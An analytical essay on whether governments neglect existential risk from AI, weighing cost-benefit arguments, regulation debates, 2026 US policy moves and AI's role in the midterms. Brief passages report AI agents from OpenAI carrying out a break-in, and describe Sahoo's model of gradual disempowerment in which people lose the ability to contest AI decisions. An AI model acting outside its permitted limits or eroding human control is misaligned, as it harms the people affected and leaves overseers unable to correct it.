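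Asset prices are worst at reflecting the risk of extinction. Imagine an AI company worth $1 trillion that can release a system with a 90% chance of raising its value to $1.5 trillion and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The company's expected value after release is 0.9 × $1.5 trillion, or $1.35 trillion, so a shareholder who considered only money would favour the release. The company can lose no more than its own value, however many people die. A trader also couldn't profit from predicting the disaster, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Shareholders have a personal reason to avoid extinction, but government officials have the same reason.

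Tabarrok grants that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways". The farmer example therefore shows only that owners take care of what they can sell.

The commenter cousin_it replied that Tabarrok's view of politicians would also make democracy pointless, because representatives who followed only their self-interest would obey the highest bidder. In cousin_it's view, democracy works to the extent that people elect representatives who serve their interests, and those interests last longer than one term. Another commenter, Seth Herd, pointed out that officials have children and grandchildren. Herd added that few officials understood the argument about existential risk, so nobody yet knew how they would respond to it. Neither commenter offered evidence, but Tabarrok had not shown that officials care only about rewards in office.

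### Is bad regulation better than none?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the AI rules then under discussion, complained that Tabarrok had not engaged with the case for regulation. He said its supporters already know that regulation often goes wrong and that companies may capture it for their own benefit. They want it anyway because they expect a world without regulation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be in even greater danger. Kokotajlo compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

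Kokotajlo wanted particular kinds of AI regulation. The minimum proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. Companies would also have to publish the goals and limits each system should have, and their reasons for believing it has them. The most ambitious proposal was a single United Nations project in which countries would vote on each major training run.

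Tabarrok's comparison with NEPA applies mainly to schemes in which a company needs permission to build a model. It applies less to reporting duties, because officials would not have to decide which models are safe, although they would still have to enforce the duties against powerful companies.

The view of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was closer to Tabarrok's. Ngo thought supporters of regulation had paid too little attention to how it could increase existential risk. Rules strict enough to satisfy people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80% might lead to totalitarianism. They might also leave governments in charge of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), which governments might do worse than companies. A commenter, Orpheus16, replied that nearly everyone doing serious AI policy work had thought about these dangers. Ngo had seen little written about them. Neither side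 compared the records of governments and companies.

Matthew Barnett shared these doubts about government and estimated how much a one-year pause would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of people died each year. If advanced AI could have saved them, the pause would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by at least 0.7 percentage points to make up for those deaths. Kokotajlo accepted this test for people who mostly care about those now alive, and guessed that a pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by ten points or more. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much above 10%, doubted that any policy could do that much but thought a 0.7-point reduction was plausible. The 0.7-point threshold is probably too high, because even very advanced AI would not prevent every death from the day it arrived.

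This calculation excludes future people, and it can still favour a pause. Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed about how dangerous AI is and how much a pause would help, and both questions matter to people alive today.

### Whom do governments serve?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses the surgery comparison in the other direction. The risky operation is building superintelligence, and the fatal condition is ordinary human mortality. Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only the effects on people who already exist.

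In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that society should not make decisions based on the interests of existing people alone and, luckily, does not. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He said they spend much less on nuclear waste and on preventing climate change than on amenities for the living, and that their debts may leave future generations worse off on balance. He added that the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had led, made only limited progress in bringing future generations into British policymaking. The critic pointed to climate plans that cover decades and nuclear waste policies that cover centuries.

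Both sides gave examples but no figures, and they disagreed less than it seemed. The critic accepted that governments value future people less than living people, and a government can strongly favour the living while still working hard to prevent extinction. Spending totals do not measure how much a government cares about future people, because storing waste safely may cost less than running hospitals. Bostrom's claim is about whose interests count, so it could be true even if politicians never faced an election.

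In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) defines policy myopia as the tendency to put visible crises ahead of hidden structural risks. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention would make this worse. Emergencies would use up the money and experts needed for prevention, and governments would hand more decisions to AI. People would then lose the skills to challenge those decisions. The result would be gradual disempowerment, a permanent loss of human control without any sudden takeover.

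Sahoo tests the idea with a simulation. In it, human capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks each year by 8% multiplied by the share of decisions that AI makes, plus another 9% if the capacity goes unused. If AI makes every decision and people stop practising, capacity falls by 17% a year, and only about 6% remains after 15 years. Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years at other rates, and considers the result robust because it occurs at every rate. But Sahoo assumed the decline, because the published equation has no term for hiring or training and capacity can therefore never grow, whatever the rates.

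The paper's historical evidence is that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in 2020 dollars. Sahoo wrongly describes this as a drop from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which would make the whole 2007 budget about $174 billion, when the government spent trillions. The percentages may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they do not show that competition for attention caused the fall, and they are weak evidence of what advanced AI would do.

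Sahoo's theory doesn't depend on elections or on future generations' lack of a vote. Even an official with a job for life could focus on a visible flood and overlook the levee that would have prevented it. Sahoo's remedies include a constitutionally protected budget for prevention, which is much closer to John and MacAskill's reforms than to Tabarrok's case for keeping government out.

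## Whether living voters already have enough at stake

A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would be terrible for people alive today, regardless of what they owe future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the harm to people alive today is enough to justify far more government spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

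Shulman and Thornley think a well-known longtermist argument is too demanding to guide a democracy. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then even a tiny cut in existential risk could justify enormous sacrifices by the living. A government that accepted this argument might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky fields, or build underground colonies and keep their residents cut off from the world. It would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care to pay for these measures. They expect that most citizens would stop supporting such a government.

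Shulman and Thornley propose that governments use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money terms. US agencies have had to do such analysis for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley want the government to fund every measure against catastrophe whose benefits exceed its costs.

### The price of a life saved

The calculation starts with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves about a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% a decade.

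Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then list measures such as stockpiling better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and funding AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average, at $2.2 million each.

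US agencies compare such a price with the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used that figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

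Agencies also discount later benefits. Shulman and Thornley choose the timing least favorable to their case, assuming that the government pays everything at the start and the risk falls only after ten years. At the highest standard discount rate, 7% a year, a life worth $7 million then counts as $3.6 million now, which is still more than $2.2 million. The table shows how the answer changes with how much the risk is cut. The cautious column uses $7 million a life and 7% a year, and the less cautious column uses $11.8 million and 3%.

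| Cut in risk over the decade | American lives saved | Cost per life | Benefit, cautious | Benefit, less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 907,500 | $0.44 million | $3.2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 0.1 points | 181,500 | $2.2 million | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.01 points | 18,150 | $22 million | $65 billion | $160 billion |

The $400 billion package passes on both sets of assumptions if it reduces the risk by 0.1 points, but fails on both if the reduction is 0.01 points. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 0.5 points. But someone who thinks the total risk is ten times lower than Ord does, and that the package would remove the same share of it as in the 0.1-point case, would get a reduction of 0.01 points (the bottom row). So even among people who agree on the value of a life, the result depends heavily on how dangerous they think the next decade is.

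Shulman and Thornley's itemized costs come to about $320 billion, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and nearly all the rest for pandemic measures. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it has at least a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade. That is a very low threshold for research grants. Restrictions on AI companies would need a better chance of preventing a catastrophe, because they could also delay useful technology, including the medical advances that Barnett counted among the losses from a pause.

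Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. Eighty per cent of $646 billion is $517 billion, so the package still passes even if only those Americans are counted.

### Ord's replies

Ord agreed that concern for the living could justify substantial spending, but did not think the estimates in the draft chapter were enough to secure it. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and its government values a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so Ord reckoned the same package would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. On Shulman and Thornley's less cautious assumptions, the benefits to Americans are 20 times the cost. The benefits to Britain would then be only 0.8 times the cost, so Britain would lose by paying for the package alone.

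Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. Ord pointed out that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that an argument is weaker if it depends on them. Thornley's counterexample was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, acting was worthwhile for the United States even alone, and more so once other countries joined.

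Ord also objected that a package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole while parts of it fail. If half of the $400 billion bought nine-tenths of the safety, then on the cautious figures the other $200 billion would buy benefits worth only $65 billion, and a government following that test should not spend it. Thornley thought each measure would plausibly pass on more realistic assumptions, and wrote a new paragraph for the chapter with less cautious estimates.

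Thornley had a weaker answer to the objection that the estimates are guesswork, and accepted that this was a major problem. Thornley said an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. But nobody can check whether these guesses are unbiased, because no catastrophe of this size has ever happened. Pandemic estimates can get round this difficulty by using past losses, but AI has no comparable record. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

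The two sides were closer on principle. Ord argued that people can value everyone equally, whenever they are born, without demanding vast sacrifices, just as they can value foreigners equally without giving everything away. Elected leaders may also appeal to ideals that the public does not yet share, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley did not object to campaigning for future generations, only to governments imposing heavy costs far beyond what living people would willingly pay.

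Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay for something on moral grounds. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so self-interested voters have little reason to fund them. In this case, future people's lack of a vote could explain why refuges are neglected.

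### Which dates fall before an election?

Future generations' lack of a vote matters less for most AI safety spending if the danger could arrive while today's voters are alive. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2059. Expert timelines for AI this powerful now run from about 2030 to mid-century. Carpenter (2026), in *‘In the interest of abundant neglect’*, repeats a former AI developer's warning that the systems "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Powerful AI might not cause disaster immediately, or at all, but a voter who is 40 today will be only 64 in 2050.

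Almost none of these dates fall within the current terms of elected officials. The next elections for president and for the House of Representatives are in November 2028. Only senators have terms long enough to reach 2030, and those elected in November 2026 will next face voters in 2032. Americans will vote in twelve more congressional elections by the end of 2050.

AI risk therefore looks more like the first version of the invented policy, in which living voters gain from prevention but not before they next vote. Politicians could neglect it because of the timing of elections alone. Giving future people a vote would still strengthen the case for prevention, and might justify spending more than living people would choose to spend for their own sake.

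Shulman and Thornley offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on political short-termism or on future generations lacking a voice. People benefit from a safer world whether or not they work for it, so few have a selfish reason to do so. Politicians also gain little by taking up the cause while most voters are unaware of the danger.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration began with a hands-off approach to AI, but that had changed by June 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry reeling from a proposed system for vetting models. Some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation.

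An executive order that month set out how the government could get early access to advanced models. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought this could become workable oversight but criticized the administration for not making it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, worried more about accountability, because the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, was treating the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

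The government also took a much blunter step on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals from using the AI company Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said that to comply it had to switch the models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

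These actions count against a simple version of Tabarrok's prediction that governments will ignore dangers from AI. They count less against his claim about existential risk, because a cyberattack can hurt voters soon, which gives even a short-sighted government reason to act. In September, Carpenter quoted a *New York Times* report that Washington had made "almost no substantive response" to AI's gravest dangers. That description overlooks the June order, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the order addresses the risk of extinction.

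The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. The high-risk category includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so most of the people these requirements protect can already vote. A lack of voting power therefore cannot explain the delay.

California sued OpenAI after a break-in by the company's AI agents in July. The timing alone is weak evidence that the state neglected prevention, because lawsuits usually follow harm and a successful one could make companies more careful. That makes the suit different from governments' habit of spending on relief rather than preparedness.

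President Trump's statements about AI risk changed between September, before the midterm elections, and November, after them. He may have been following public opinion, but he may also have been learning about the risk or addressing different audiences.

### AI in the midterms

Voters were already uneasy about AI before the election. In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with similar support in both parties. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest split almost evenly between those who preferred the Democrats, those who preferred the Republicans and those who gave some other answer.

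How much AI appears to have affected votes depends on the question pollsters asked. In *Special Edition* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, cites polling in which 65% of voters said AI would be important to their choice, but he does not name the pollster. Data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Yet a Republican pollster quoted in Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) found that AI came last among the issues driving votes, at 1%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

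These results are compatible, since a voter can call AI important and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. A politician deciding what to campaign on will care more about the issues that decide votes.

Local ballots let people vote on one issue at a time, and opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 such contests. Mills mentions worries about electricity bills, water and the environment, where residents could feel the effects soon after construction. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thought wider anxiety about AI also played a part. The results are strong evidence that voters will act against AI companies, but they do not measure how much voters would give up to reduce the risk of extinction.

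Industry groups also spent heavily through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts their spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes such spending as an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

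Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

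*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. Money may still work where voters are not watching, by helping candidates in safe seats or frightening legislators away from a bill. If legislators are too afraid to propose a bill, election results will not show that effect.

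### Four explanations for the same record

If short electoral horizons were the main cause of neglect, politicians would act on dangers that voters might notice soon and neglect the rest. The attention to cybersecurity and data centres fits this prediction. A Democratic adviser quoted by Mills noticed that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. The June order fits less well, since Trump cannot run for president again, though his party faced the midterms.

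If industry money drove these decisions, governments would spare the companies that pay. The EU's delay fits that explanation, since companies facing new duties would want it, but the American vetting system is hard to explain this way. The ban on Anthropic's models is a weaker test because Anthropic funds the side that wants stronger safeguards. Even if Leading the Future's donors had all the influence they paid for, it need not have protected a rival.

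A government worried mainly about China would keep powerful models away from foreigners and avoid slowing American companies. The June ban targeted foreign nationals, as expected, but it also cut off Anthropic's American customers. The government relented after 18 days, perhaps because it feared losing ground to China or because the security problem had been solved.

Officials may also think the risk is small. Someone who expects Shulman and Thornley's package to cut the risk by 0.01 points should reject it, however patient and public-spirited they are. They would take AI more seriously after a break-in or an alarming new model. A politician who looks only to the next election would probably do the same, because voters notice those events too, so this reaction makes it hard to tell the two kinds of official apart.

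To distinguish short-termism from disagreement about the risk, we would need to know what officials believed when they made their decisions. If they privately expected a serious danger after 2028 and still refused to pay for prevention before then, disagreement about the risk could not be the reason. The public record of 2025 and 2026 contains little evidence of what they believed, and the Trump administration has kept secret the framework that might provide some.
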